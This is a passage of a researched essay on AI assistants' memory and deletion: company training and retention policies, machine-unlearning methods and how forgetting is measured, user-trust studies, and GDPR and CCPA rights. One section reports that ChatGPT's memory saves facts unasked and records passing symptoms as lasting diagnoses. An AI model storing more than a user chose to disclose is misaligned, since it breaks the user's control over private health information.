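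In Anthropic's *How Do You Use Personal Data in Model Training?*, as in OpenAI's explanation, the company points out that a model doesn't store its training text like a database. That is true, but a model can still learn a passage well enough to reproduce it. Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, explain a standard measure of this. Researchers train many models with a certain example and many without it, then compare how often each group gets that example right. If models trained on Dana's chats completed a sentence about her illness correctly 30% of the time, and models trained without them did so 1% of the time, the memorization score would be 0.29. (These figures are invented.)

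Unusual examples score highest, because nothing else in the data would have taught the model the answer. The researchers' example is a picture of a cat labeled "chair." By the same reasoning, one more message containing "I have multiple sclerosis" teaches a model almost nothing, but a message that combines a rare surname, an employer and the illness is more likely to leave a trace in the model.

### What four companies promise

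The rules below are for personal accounts.

| Company | Training on chats | How long the company may keep them | If the user deletes a chat before training | If the model has already learned from it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, late 2026 | On by default | Until the user deletes them; training data for as long as "reasonably necessary" | OpenAI deletes it within 30 days, unless it has already separated the chat from the account | No promise |
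| Anthropic, undated pages | The user must choose | Up to five years, de-identified, if the user allows training | Anthropic won't use it for future models | It stays in trained models and in training runs under way |
| Google, August 2026 | On by default for adults | 18 months by default; three years for chats that reviewers have read | Google deletes it, but not a copy that reviewers have read | No promise |
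| Meta, 2024 to 2026 | On, with no opt-out in the United States as of November 2025 | No period in its instructions for deleting chats | Meta won't use it for future training | No promise |

Anthropic's promise is the clearest of the four and the only one that openly describes its limit. Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* explains that deleting a chat keeps it out of future training but not out of runs already in progress or models already trained. The present rules date from Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025). Existing users had until 8 October 2025 to decide whether to allow training, and after that they had to choose before they could continue using Claude. Allowing training extends retention from 30 days to five years.

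It isn't obvious how a company can keep a promise like this after de-identifying a chat. Anthropic removes the link to the user's ID before using the chat for training, and it doesn't explain how it would find the training copy if Dana later deleted the chat. OpenAI exempts chats that it has already de-identified and separated from the account. This is more candid than a promise it couldn't keep, but it means that Dana can delete the chat on her screen while a copy of the text remains.

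When a user turns training off, Anthropic stops using both old and new chats for future training. OpenAI promises only that it won't train on new conversations, according to its *How your data is used to improve model performance*. A ChatGPT user who wants old conversations left out would do well to delete them too. Archiving them isn't enough, because archived chats remain eligible for training while the setting is on.

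If Dana had turned training off but pressed thumbs-up because she liked the email to her manager, OpenAI could still train on the entire conversation, including the diagnosis. OpenAI didn't mention this exception in the version of the page dated 13 March 2026. Anthropic stores a rated conversation for up to five years and may also train on it. Feedback to Google includes up to the last 24 hours of the user's chats, which Google may keep for three years. A person who rates a reply probably means only to comment on it, not to give permission to use the chat.

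Training settings have other exceptions, some of which apply only to certain users. OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT* describes programs for sensitive work, such as cybersecurity, in which the company may train on a session even when the user has turned training off. Anthropic may use conversations flagged for a safety review to train the models that its safeguards team uses. Google's settings don't control whether it uses chats to create anonymized data for improving its services.

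There is less evidence on Meta, and it is older. Axios' *Meta's AI feasts on user data* (2024) reported that Meta promised not to use deleted conversations for future training and let people opt out only in Brazil and Europe. PolitiFact reported in November 2025 that US users of Meta's chatbot still couldn't opt out. Meta continues to say that it uses interactions with its AIs to improve them.

Whether deletion keeps a chat out of training therefore depends on when the training run starts. If Dana deletes Monday's chat in March, a run that starts in April shouldn't include it, but one that started in February may have used it already. She can't see when runs start. The company will eventually retire the affected model, but that helps her only if the next model doesn't carry over what the old one learned. A company can build a new model by continuing to train the old weights. OpenAI also uses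 its models to generate some of its training data, so Dana's chat could in principle influence a later model that way, though the effect of one chat would probably be tiny.

### What removal from a model would mean

The clearest standard is the model that the company would have had without the data. The survey *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) defines unlearning as exact if removing the data requested for deletion from a trained model produces the same distribution of models as training a new model from scratch on everything else.

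The definition concerns distributions because training involves chance. The software starts from random weights and shuffles the data, so two runs on identical data give slightly different models. No single retrained model can therefore serve as the correct answer.

Approximate unlearning allows a small difference between the two distributions. For every set R of possible models:

Pr[retrained model is in R] ≤ e^ε × Pr[unlearned model is in R] + δ

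Pr[unlearned model is in R] ≤ e^ε × Pr[retrained model is in R] + δ

Here ε (epsilon) limits the ratio between the two probabilities, and δ (delta) is a small extra allowance. Smaller values of both make the guarantee stronger, and if both are zero, unlearning is exact. Let R be all the models that would name Dana's illness when asked about her, and suppose 2% of retrained models would do so by chance. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.001, e^ε is about 1.105, so the chance that the unlearned model names it must be between about 1.7% and 2.3%. Someone who saw the model name the illness would learn almost nothing about whether Dana's chats had been in the training data.

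Checking this condition directly would require retraining the model many times, which approximate unlearning is meant to avoid. Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, call full retraining computationally infeasible for models with billions of parameters. Companies do train such models, but they can't retrain them for every deletion.

### Splitting the data into shards

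In 2021, Lucas Bourtoule and colleagues proposed a way to make exact unlearning cheaper, called SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training). It works as follows:

1. The company divides the training data into shards, say 20, that don't overlap.
2. It trains a separate model on each shard, and no model sees another's data.
3. Within each shard, it adds the data in slices and saves a copy of the model before each new slice.
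4. To answer a question, it runs all 20 models and combines their predictions, for instance by a vote.
5. When somebody asks for a deletion, it removes the data, goes back to the copy saved before the slice that contained it, and repeats the training from there.

The other 19 models were not trained on Dana's chat, so they need no change. One request therefore affects one of the 20 models, or 5% of the system. Because that model is retrained without the data, the deletion is exact.

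The saving shrinks quickly as requests arrive. If each request falls in a random shard, the chance that a particular shard escapes one request is 19/20, and the expected share of shards affected by k requests is

1 − (19/20)^k

| Requests | Expected share of shards to retrain |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 10 | 40% |
| 20 | 64% |
| 100 | 99.4% |

With 100 deletion requests, there is an 89% chance that every shard needs retraining. A popular assistant probably receives that many in well under a minute.

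The company could put all of one person's chats in the same shard. If Dana wanted to delete ten chats, the company would then retrain one model instead of an average of eight. This wouldn't help if a hundred different people requested deletions. The company could instead collect requests for a month and handle them together, but it would then retrain nearly every model each month, and SISA would save little compared with training one new model without the deleted chats.

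SISA is also poorly suited to language models. With 20 shards, each reply would require running 20 models, each trained on a twentieth of the data. A company could reduce these problems by using one large base model, trained without users' conversations, for all the shards and splitting only the fine-tuning data. It would still have to run the model once per shard to combine the predictions.

Companies already replace their models regularly, so they may be able to achieve exact deletion at lower cost. A company could train each new model from weights that were never trained on users' chats, leave out everything deleted so far, and retire the old model by a published date. Deletion would then be exact, but delayed until the old model was retired. Anthropic's promise about future training is close to the step of leaving out deleted chats, but it sets no date for retiring a model that has already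 learned from one.

### Pushing a model away from its data

Most methods for language models adjust the trained weights and accept an approximate result. The simplest, gradient ascent, reverses the direction of training. Ordinary training lowers the error on a text, and gradient ascent raises it on the text to be forgotten. The software minimizes

L = −(average of ℓ over the forget set) = average of log p

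where the forget set is the data that the user wants removed and p is the probability that the model gives to the original text.

Log p falls without limit as p approaches zero, so the software can always reduce L further by damaging the model more. Lee, Kim and Jo (2026) call this "catastrophic collapse" in *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*. Most versions therefore add a term that keeps the error low on other data, called the retain set, but the two terms conflict and are hard to balance.

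Negative preference optimization, or NPO, was a 2024 answer to this. It treats the text to be forgotten as a reply that people have rejected. Let r be the probability that the changing model gives to the text, divided by the probability that the original model gave it. NPO minimizes the average over the forget set of

L = (2/β) × log(1 + r^β)

where β is a constant that the researchers choose. Unlike log p, this expression can't fall below zero. The force with which an example pushes on the weights, compared with gradient ascent, is 2r^β / (1 + r^β). With β = 1, that gives:

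| Probability of the text, compared with the original model | Push under gradient ascent | Push under NPO |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 1 | 1 |
| A tenth | 1 | 0.18 |
| A hundredth | 1 | 0.02 |

NPO's updates therefore weaken once the model has become unlikely to produce the text, whereas gradient ascent's stay just as strong. NPO makes Dana's message improbable compared with the old model, but exact unlearning requires matching a model retrained without the message, and that model might not give it an especially low probability.

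Other methods train the model to answer "I don't know," or scramble its internal representation of the forgotten material. Shankar and colleagues reviewed several families of methods and concluded that none matches a model retrained without the data. They explain that gradient ascent takes the model along a new path instead of retracing the one training took, which leaves much of what the model learned in place.

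### Untraining and unlearning

Triantafillou and colleagues argue that researchers use the word "unlearning" for two different goals. Untraining removes the effect of training on particular examples, and they put a user's request to delete personal data in this category. Unlearning, in their narrower sense, removes a whole concept or behaviour, of which the examples are only samples. A company that wants a model to lose its knowledge of how to make a weapon needs unlearning.

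Untraining would produce a model that had never been trained on Dana's chats. It could still explain, from other training data, what multiple sclerosis is and that heat can make it worse. Unlearning the concept would remove that information for everyone, including patients who need it. A researcher who judged Dana's deletion by whether the model can still discuss the illness would therefore mark a correct result as a failure.

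The distinction also affects what Dana has to list. The two goals coincide if the forget set contains every example of a concept. But suppose she deletes Monday's chat and overlooks Tuesday's, in which the assistant mentioned her diagnosis. Perfect untraining on Monday's chat would leave whatever the model learned from Tuesday's. Dana's goal falls between the two, because she wants to remove every trace of one fact about herself without touching general knowledge. The definitions don't directly cover this. A company could do it by using lineage to find Tuesday's chat and then untraining on both chats, but it would need to link its memory records to its training data, which de-identification makes harder.

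### Whether the information is gone

Several researchers have tested whether unlearning methods remove information or only stop the model from producing it. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, by Xiaoyu Xu and colleagues, applied six methods to two open models. The models often seemed to have forgotten, but a little further training restored their earlier behaviour. The researchers also compared the models' internal representations before and after unlearning. These had largely survived when the forgetting was easy to reverse, and were more deeply damaged when it wasn't.

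Lee and colleagues wanted a way to see this without retraining the model. They used Llama-3.2-1B, a small open model, and TOFU, a standard set of questions about invented authors. They compared models trained on all the data, models trained on all but a tenth of it, and models trained on all of it and then put through an unlearning method.

The researchers used a test called activation patching. As a model processes a question, each of its layers passes a list of numbers to the next. The researchers ran the fully trained model and replaced one layer's numbers with those from another model. They then measured how much less likely the correct answer became.

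- With numbers from the model that never saw the authors, the answer should become much less likely, because the information isn't there.
- With numbers from the unlearned model, the answer should become less likely by the same amount if the information is gone. If the fully trained model can still read the answer out of those numbers, the unlearned model had kept it.

The Unlearning Depth Score divides the unlearned model's drop in each layer by the drop for a model that never saw the authors, then averages these ratios, giving more weight to layers that hold more of the information. A score of 0 means the information is intact, and 1 means it is erased. Suppose the drops for the model that never saw the authors are 2 in one layer and 1 in another, and the drops for the unlearned model are 0.5 and 1. The ratios are 0.25 and 1. Weighted by the first model's drops, they give a score of (2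 × 0.25 + 1 × 1) / 3 = 0.5. In such a model, the information might appear erased from the final layers while an earlier layer still held most of the answer.

The score gave sensible results on models with a known history. A model that had missed half of the authors to be forgotten scored 0.496, and one that had missed a tenth of them scored 0.153. The researchers then compared the score with 19 other measures. The table shows how often each would correctly rank a model that had learned the authors against one that hadn't, where guessing would give 50%. The last column shows how robust each measure was to brief retraining on the forgotten data. A value of 1 means the measure changed by the same amount in the unlearned model as in a model that never had the data.

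| Measure | Correct ranking | Stability after retraining on the forgotten data |
|---|---|---|
| Unlearning Depth Score | 97% | 0.90 |
| Reading answers from the internal layers | 93% | 0.81 |
| Probability of the correct answer | 82% | 0.64 |
| Overlap between the model's answer and the correct one | 72% | 0.20 |

The last row is closest to what a user would do, asking the model and seeing whether it answers, but it is one of the less reliable measures. The retraining tests covered 150 models made with eight unlearning methods, so this isn't specific to one method. The study is about how to measure forgetting, and its models were tiny by current standards, so it can't be used to estimate how much a commercial model would retain. But it does undermine a company's claim to have removed something when the evidence is that the model no longer repeats it.

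Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh (2026), in *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap*, ask whether a company could show a user that it had acted on a request. They tested eleven methods on models with one, three and eight billion parameters and scored each on four points:

- whether the model lost the requested data
- whether it kept everything else
- whether an outsider could tell from its answers that somebody had requested the deletion
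- whether the company could demonstrate the change

No method passed on all four.

| Method | Lost the data | Kept the rest | Hid the request | Company could demonstrate it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | No | No | Partly | No |
| Gradient ascent with a retain set | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| NPO | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Preference training with substitute answers (DPO) | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

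Ten of the eleven failed to preserve the model's other knowledge. The third point matters for privacy in its own right, because if a model becomes evasive whenever somebody mentions Dana's health, a colleague could guess that she asked a company to remove something.

The company's demonstration compares the original model with the unlearned one. For each word of a text, the software subtracts the log probability under the unlearned model from the log probability under the original, then averages these differences to get the gap. A large gap on Dana's messages and almost none on other people's would show that the company had changed how the model handles hers. For methods that leave too small a gap, Tiwary and colleagues add a training step that widens it to 6, which makes the text about 400 times less likely per word (e⁶ ≈ 403).

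I don't think this is evidence of deletion, because a company can train a model to produce the gap whether or not the information is gone. In their final step, the researchers let the *original* model draft each reply, to keep the deployed system useful and its secrets hidden. The software measures the gap for each draft and, if the gap is too large, rejects the draft and asks for another without the rejected words. The average scores for forgetting and for keeping the rest rose from about 0.75 to about 0.90. But the model that writes the answers learned from the deleted data, and nothing has been removed from it.

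The small models in these experiments were deliberately trained on the forgotten material. Dana's chat would be one among a vast number, and its trace would probably be much fainter and harder to extract. That is some comfort to her, but it also means a company would struggle to show her whether the trace existed.

### Keeping the data out in the first place

Since removal is so hard to verify, the better protections come before training. The most direct is not to train on memory. OpenAI already excludes the content of business, education and healthcare workspaces from training by default, and it exempts temporary chats in personal accounts. A company could extend the same rule to remembered information and still train on ordinary chats by default. It would also have to exclude conversations in which the assistant used a memory, such as Dana's holiday chat. ChatGPT's source labels already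 identify many of those replies, though not everything that influenced them. The company would lose some useful data from its most regular users.

Filtering keeps more of the data. OpenAI's *Privacy Designed with Intelligence* (2025) describes a tool called Privacy Filter that finds and masks personal information in training data. In April 2026, the company released a version for others to use. Data Privacy + Security Insider's *OpenAI's New Privacy Filter* (2026) lists names, addresses, account numbers and private dates among the things the filter detects. Anthropic also filters or obscures sensitive data before training.

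A filter of this kind would remove Dana's name and leave "I have just learned I have multiple sclerosis and haven't told my manager." Removing the name is enough for most people, because the sentence could be about thousands of others. It works less well for somebody with a rare disease in a small profession, whose details identify them without a name. Models also memorize these unusual combinations more readily than common ones.

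Both companies also train their models not to reveal private information. This is worth doing, but it only suppresses the information, so it has the weakness that the tests above exposed.

A delay before training would make deletion more useful with little downside. If a company waited 90 days before adding a chat to its training data, Dana could delete the chat within that time and know that no model had been trained on it. Anthropic's promise already covers chats deleted before a training run starts, but the company gives no minimum wait, so a user could have a year to delete a chat or only a day. A delay would not help people who realize what they disclosed only after it ends. It would also make the training data slightly older, which should matter little for teaching a model to hold a conversation.

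Differential privacy works during training, usually by limiting how far any one example can move the weights and adding random noise to each change. The trained model must be about as likely with a person's data as without it, within limits set by ε and δ. This condition has the same form as the one for approximate unlearning. The company would therefore meet the (ε, δ) condition for one person's request by doing nothing, because the model never depended much on that person.

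The guarantee weakens as more people request deletion. For a group of k people, the limit on the ratio becomes e^(kε). With ε = 1, one person's data can change a probability by a factor of about 2.7, but for a hundred people the factor is e¹⁰⁰, which is too large to be a useful limit. If the software limits the effect of each chat and Dana has ten, her ε is ten times larger, so a company would have to limit the effect of each person instead. The noise also makes the model less accurate, and a stronger guarantee reduces accuracy further. Xu and colleagues add that differential privacy limits the influence of training data but doesn't remove data when someone later requests it. A user who asked for deletion would be assured only that her data had never had much influence, and some people would reasonably want the data left out.

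### Separate weights for each user

A company could also keep what a model learns from Dana in an adapter, a small set of weights used only for her. Suppose one part of a model is a grid of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers, or about 16.8 million. The software leaves that grid unchanged and trains two thin grids, one 4,096 by 8 and the other 8 by 4,096. When Dana uses the assistant, it adds their product to the large grid. Together the thin grids have 65,536 numbers, about 0.4% of the original.

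If Dana leaves, the company deletes her adapter. The shared model was never trained on her conversations, so the deletion is exact and requires no unlearning. This is SISA with one person per shard, but without combining many models for each answer. Replies to other users also couldn't reveal her diagnosis, as they could if the company had fine-tuned a shared model on her conversations.

The adapter helps less if Dana wants to remove only her diagnosis. The company would have to train a new adapter on her remaining chats, which is feasible for one person's data but takes more work than deleting a row. It would need to have kept her chats and to find the ones that imply her illness. It would also have to delete backups of the old adapter, or make them unreadable by encrypting each one and destroying the key. Dana couldn't read the adapter to check what it held, so she would lose the main benefit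 of an inspectable store.

Some experimental systems in the survey by Ding and colleagues write experience into add-on weights like these. It is unclear whether any deployed assistant does this for individual users. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Microsoft describe the memory in their consumer assistants as stored information that the software supplies to a shared model. Stored information is better for a user who wants to read, correct and remove single facts, provided the company does not also train the shared model on those facts.

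## How memory affects trust and disclosure

Letting users read and delete an assistant's memory gives them a reason to trust the assistant, but they may still not trust it, and trusting it may not lead them to tell it more. Somebody can also distrust a company and still ask its chatbot about a lump at two in the morning, because nobody else is awake. What people say about memory may therefore not match how they rate a chatbot after using it, and neither may match what they type into it.

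### What people think an assistant remembers

For *AI Never Forgets* (2026), Chen, Molina and colleagues interviewed 20 ChatGPT users from varied backgrounds. Most were unpleasantly surprised to learn what ChatGPT remembered about them. They thought its memory was more detailed and accurate than a person's, but less forgiving, because it neither forgets nor feels anything. They also thought being remembered helps build a relationship with a chatbot, as it does with a friend.

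The surprise suggests that some of these people's trust depended on not having looked at what the assistant remembered. A company that shows users more of what the assistant remembers about them may therefore lose some trust at first, but that would not mean the memory page had failed.

People also disagree about what deletion does. One interviewee in the study by Zhang and colleagues could delete a memory in the app but was "skeptical whether it will be deleted from their database." According to *What should AI forget?*, Lisa Malki and colleagues found that chatbot users in the UK often misunderstand what deleting their data accomplishes.

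Zhang and colleagues argue that users' beliefs about an assistant's memory change what they disclose. Users who think memory ends with the chat window may say things they would otherwise keep back. Users who think the assistant is always analysing them may censor themselves, and one interviewee compared having things inferred about them to "running naked." Several interviewees already held back bank details, ID numbers or political views, and one didn't want the assistant to have memory at all. But some wanted an assistant that would remember what they had confided, and for them companionship often outweighed privacy. These findings come from interviews with 18 people, and the researchers didn't compare the answers with the participants' chats.

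### What people say they would accept

Jawaid and colleagues, who built the voice assistant REMORA, surveyed 50 people in one city, mostly recruited through one institutional network. They report that 92% worried about privacy and that 64% would nonetheless accept an assistant that listened to their conversations with consent.

Both figures include mild answers. The 92% (46 people) includes anyone who was at least "slightly concerned," and the 64% (32 people) combines "yes" with "maybe." Still, at least 28 of the 50 people (46 + 32 − 50) must have been both worried and open to the idea, so worry about memory doesn't necessarily mean refusal.

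The researchers conclude that "acceptance is purchased with control." Their survey can't show this, because it never varied how much control people would have. To test it, they could have described an assistant with reliable deletion to half the sample and one without it to the other half, then compared the answers.

The percentages also don't generalise far. Even a random sample of 50 would have a margin of error of about 13 points either way on the 64%, and this sample wasn't random. Many respondents may have been students, since 44% thought the assistant would help most in discussions with teachers or mentors. REMORA also records speech, including other people's, so someone might refuse to use it but be happy to use memory in ChatGPT.

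Ten people with memory difficulties later tried the prototype. They were comfortable with it once they understood what it was recording, but the sessions were short and scripted, and the research team was in the room.

### How people rate a chatbot that remembers

People's ratings of a chatbot they have used are better evidence than their answers about an imagined one. *What should AI forget?* summarises a 2025 pilot study by Zhicheng Yan, Joel Fischer and Jérémie Clos, *Remembering Things Makes Chatbots Sound Smarter, but Less Trustworthy*, in which memory lowered people's assessments of a chatbot when they couldn't see what it remembered and improved them when a display showed it. The summary gives no sample or effect sizes, so the study gives reason to expect that visibility matters but doesn't show how much.

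The result is plausible because advice like the Norway suggestion may seem uncanny to Dana until she can see the memory behind it. Similarly, most of the 15 participants in the FENCE trial trusted an assistant's memory more when they could set standing rules for it.

People can also come to trust a chatbot more without understanding it better. In *Neural Transparency* (2025), people designed their own chatbots, and some of them saw a display of the personality traits their instructions would produce. Those who saw the display rated their trust in their chatbot at 5.60 on average, against 5.13 for those who didn't. The difference is 0.46 standard deviations (Cohen's d), so a randomly chosen person with the display would give a higher rating than a randomly chosen person without it about 63% of the time. But the display did not make people more confident that they could predict their chatbot's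 behavior. The researchers suggest that it may just have made them more comfortable.

That experiment had only 80 participants, its result was barely statistically significant, and the display did not involve memory. Even so, a memory page could raise trust in the same way, whether or not it was complete.

*MEM-STRESS* (2026) describes a field study of a chatbot for managing stress. One version remembered measurements from each participant's wearable device, such as changes from their usual readings, and the other didn't. About 41% of the people with the first version praised its memory or its use of their data, and they tended to feel better understood. The two versions didn't differ significantly in usability, and people rated the recommendations from both about the same. Both groups wanted the chatbot to remember more of their conversations.

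### What people tell it

Users of AI companions interviewed for *Chatting with Confidants or Corporations?* (2026) said they shared more personal information over time, as the companion remembered earlier conversations and they felt closer to it. One said it became easier "to feel comfortable and share, or even overshare, especially by mistake." Another was more careful with ChatGPT, which they thought of as "the very intelligent box that I put information into."

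The interviews are people's own accounts of how their habits changed. Familiarity, affection and the companion's memory grew together, so the interviews can't separate their effects.

The stress chatbot allows a better comparison because only one group had the version with memory. That group wrote more about their bodies, by 0.56 standard deviations, most likely because the chatbot had opened conversations by mentioning their measurements. They did not use significantly more words about distress or emotion, so there is no clear sign that memory led them to confide more about their feelings.

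Quan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support*, gave 19 people an emotional-support companion with memory for 14 days. Participants held 1,093 sessions, about four a day each. Over the two weeks, their messages grew shorter and they rated the companion as more helpful. They might have been disclosing less, or they might no longer have needed to repeat background the companion remembered. The study had no comparison group using a companion without memory, so its results can't distinguish between these explanations. The paper also cites earlier work on CareCall, a service for public health check-ins, in which long-term memory supported greater disclosure about health.

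People already tell general assistants a great deal. Zaman and Hoque (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, examined 179,057 ChatGPT conversations donated by 1,057 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. A language model found personal health information in 21% of them. The category is broad and includes diet, exercise and sleep, but it also includes symptoms, mental health and drug use. More than 95% of the memories ChatGPT saved came without an explicit request, close to what Dash and colleagues found. (The donations may overlap with those Garimella used, so the two analyses may not be independent.)

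Zaman and Hoque also found that ChatGPT's memory tends to turn passing symptoms into lasting diagnostic traits. A user who types "my hands have been tingling this week" has disclosed a symptom and may have deliberately stopped there. If the assistant then records that they have a nerve condition, it has stored more than they chose to disclose.

The conversations can't show whether people would have said less with memory off. People in countries where a doctor is expensive or far away may have felt they had little choice.

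### Where the controls are ambiguous

Trust in a control is justified only if people understand what it does. Li and colleagues examined the privacy controls of six platforms between 19 November 2024 and 2 January 2025, testing each signed out, on a free account and, where available, on a paid account. They opened every menu, shared conversations with a second account and then deleted everything. Only three platforms had anything like memory at the time.

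| Platform | Memory controls | Where a control could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Ask it to remember or forget something; view and delete entries in settings | Deleting a chat left the memories made from it, and deleting a memory left the chat |
| Gemini | The same, and users could type entries in directly | Deleting a chat left saved information in place, and a public link to the chat kept working |
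| Character.ai | Pin a message so that a character remembers it, or unpin it | "Remove" hid a character and its chats but did not erase them |
| Claude | None, as it had no memory | Deleting one conversation did not affect the user's other data |
| Meta AI | None found | Users had to delete a shared link separately, on a page called "Saved" |
| Pi | None found | Its policy offered a right to delete data, but its chat interface had no delete option |

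Most controls affected only the conversation or page in front of the user. The researchers reported only one exception that worked consistently, the button for deleting all chat history, which Pi and Character.ai lacked. Character.ai also reserved the right to keep a user's public character after they deleted their account if the character had become popular enough, but did not say how popular it had to be.

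Typing "forget that" is the most natural way to control an assistant's memory, but the least precise. Li and colleagues warn that plain-language commands may make people feel more in control, even though people can't easily predict or check what the commands will do. They suggest that the assistant ask a clarifying question. For example, if Dana typed "forget my diagnosis," it could ask whether she also wanted to delete the chat about her manager and anything it had concluded from her illness.

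The timing of controls was a problem too, because users couldn't know before sending a message whether ChatGPT would make a memory of it.

The study provides little evidence on whether controls were hard to find, because it was a walkthrough by experts, with no ordinary users. The FENCE trial is better evidence, since few of its participants found the memory page on their own. Some of the walkthrough's details are also out of date (Claude has since gained memory), and its text and summary table are inconsistent about which platforms let people opt out of certain uses of their data. Its lasting contribution is the distinction between controls that affect one screen and controls that affect everything the company holds.

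### How many people use the controls

A search found no figures on how many people open, edit or switch off an assistant's memory, though the companies must have them. The closest research is *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations* (Wang, Ho and Koyejo, 2025), which recruited 400 ChatGPT users and 400 Gemini users to study how personalization changes a chatbot's answers. Its questionnaire asked ChatGPT users whether they had known about memory, how many entries they had, whether they planned to remove any, and whether they wanted instructions for turning personalization off. Gemini users got a very similar form.

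The article doesn't report the answers, though the researchers have released their data. Even a full count would have gaps. The form told people to make sure memory was on, so without a record of their earlier settings, it couldn't show how many had already turned it off. About half of the 1,606 people who started the survey didn't finish, some because they were reluctant to create or log into an account, and these may well have been the people who cared most about privacy.

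The remaining evidence is anecdotal. One person interviewed by Zhang and colleagues had turned memory on and "never opened the management interface." Another, an AI researcher, had never used memory.

### Earned trust and misplaced trust

The optimistic view is that people worry about memory mainly because they can't see it or undo it, so giving them control earns trust that is deserved. If users can see what the assistant holds and reliably delete it, they have good reason to relax. They then tell the assistant what it needs to know, and it helps them more. Li and colleagues argue that companies would gain too, because showing that they handle data responsibly should strengthen users' trust and keep them on the platform longer.

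On the pessimistic view, memory controls are dangerous because they reassure people. A memory page that lists half of what the assistant can recall looks just as trustworthy as a complete one. Dana might have kept her illness to herself if the assistant had no delete button. Instead, she mentions it because she expects to be able to delete it later, but some of the information remains after deletion.

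The two views differ on how well deletion works, how often people use it and how much more they disclose because it exists, all of which researchers could measure. The audit by Jarin and colleagues gives rough numbers for how well deletion works. After ordinary chats, deleting the memories as well as the chats cut the share of direct questions that brought back a detail from 35.0% to 26.7% for ChatGPT, and from 10.1% to 0.6% for Claude.

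If a delete button leads someone to disclose more private details, it stops protecting them once the extra disclosure brings back as many details as deletion prevents from coming back. With ChatGPT, a private detail has a 35.0% chance of coming back if it is kept and a 26.7% chance if it is deleted. Assuming these chances are the same for every detail, someone who deletes everything private reaches that point when they disclose 35.0 ÷ 26.7 ≈ 1.31 times as much, or 31% more. If they delete only one private detail in five, the average chance of a detail coming back is 0.8 × 35.0 + 0.2 × 26.7 ≈ 33.3%, and they reach that point at only 5% more disclosure.

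| Private details the user later deletes | Extra disclosure that cancels the benefit, ChatGPT | Extra disclosure that cancels the benefit, Claude |
|---|---|---|
| All | 31% | Roughly 1,600% |
| One in five | 5% | 23% |

The top right figure is very rough because 0.6% is within the audit's margin for grading errors and the audit was small. But the bottom row shows that even nearly perfect deletion protects people only modestly if they seldom use it. If a delete button mainly reassures users, a company could fix it and still leave most of them more exposed than before.

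Extra disclosure isn't harmful in itself, since someone who finally tells an assistant about a symptom and gets good advice to see a doctor may be much better off, whatever the company keeps. The calculation also assumes that the user would have held back without the button, but many people wouldn't have. Zaman and Hoque's conversations suggest that many users disclose health problems with little thought of memory.

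I lean towards the pessimistic view for the products as the audit found them, except perhaps Claude. Deletion in ChatGPT and Replika was too unreliable to deserve much confidence, and the display experiment suggests that people can come to trust a chatbot more without feeling any better able to predict it. The case is incomplete, though, because none of these studies gave people different memory controls and compared what they typed.

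A provider could run that test when it introduces a control. It could give a new memory page to a random group of users first, then compare how often the two groups mention subjects such as health and money, and count how many people open the page. The provider should ask participants for consent beforehand, because the test would require scanning private conversations for sensitive subjects. Outside researchers could run a weaker version with donated chat histories, comparing what the same people typed before and after a control arrived, but the model and people's habits would also have changed over that time.

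## Complaints, lawsuits and the law

If an assistant repeats Dana's diagnosis after she has deleted it, she can turn to the law. European and Californian law give people rights to see, correct and erase what companies hold about them. How far those rights apply to an assistant's memory is unsettled, because no court or regulator appears to have ruled on it directly. The lawsuits and orders so far concern related practices such as advertising, tracking code and training, though a German judgment of September 2026 comes close to addressing assistant memory.

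### How the rights apply to a memory and a model

The GDPR covers any information about an identifiable person, so it covers saved memories even though it doesn't mention them. The California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA) is similarly broad, but it applies only to businesses that meet certain thresholds, such as annual revenue above about $26 million.

| Right | Saved fact: "Dana has multiple sclerosis" | Derived summary or note | Trained model |
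|---|---|---|---|
| EU: ground for keeping it | Explicit consent, because it is health data | Explicit consent if it reveals her illness; otherwise a weaker ground may do | Companies usually claim a legitimate interest; health data is disputed |
| EU: access | Yes | Yes, including conclusions she never stated | Only if the model contains her personal data |
| EU: erasure | Yes, once she withdraws consent | Yes, on the same terms | Only if the model contains her personal data, and the method is unsettled |
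| California: access | Yes | Yes, because inferences count as personal information | Arguably, if the model can output the information |
| California: deletion | Yes, because she supplied it | Uncertain, because the company wrote it | Uncertain |

Three of the GDPR's six lawful grounds could justify memory: consent, necessity for a contract with the user, and the company's "legitimate interest," which it has to weigh against the user's interests. Dana's options depend on which ground the provider has chosen. If it relies on consent, as Google does for Gemini's memory in the EU, she can withdraw that consent. If it relies on legitimate interest, as Mistral does for ordinary details, she can object, and the company must stop unless it has compelling reasons to continue.

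Legitimate interest isn't enough for data about health, religion, politics, sexual orientation and a few other subjects (the regulation's "special categories"), so a company generally needs explicit consent. "Dana has multiple sclerosis" qualifies, but "Dana prefers cool destinations" is harder to classify. In a 2022 Lithuanian case about officials' published declarations of interests, the EU's Court of Justice held that the protection extends to data from which somebody could deduce a sensitive fact, as a partner's name can reveal a person's sexual orientation. The note about cool destinations reveals nothing by itself, but it might reveal the illness when combined with a calendar full of neurology appointments. Whether a sentence is protected could therefore depend on what else the assistant has stored about the person.

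An access request is the legal remedy for the visibility gap. The company must normally supply a copy of the person's data within a month, and the copy should include whatever the memory page leaves out. The company must also give "any available information" about the source of data that it didn't collect from the person. Lawyers could argue over whether a note the model wrote about Dana counts as such data. Even if it does, a provider that never recorded where the note came from has no source information to give her.

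Both laws also let users demand that a company correct errors in their data, including in information it only inferred. Loomba and Leong describe a user with a gluten allergy who asks for a bakery for a friend who loves sponge cake. An assistant might wrongly infer that the user is no longer allergic, and that error would affect later recommendations without the user noticing. European law requires companies to keep personal data accurate.

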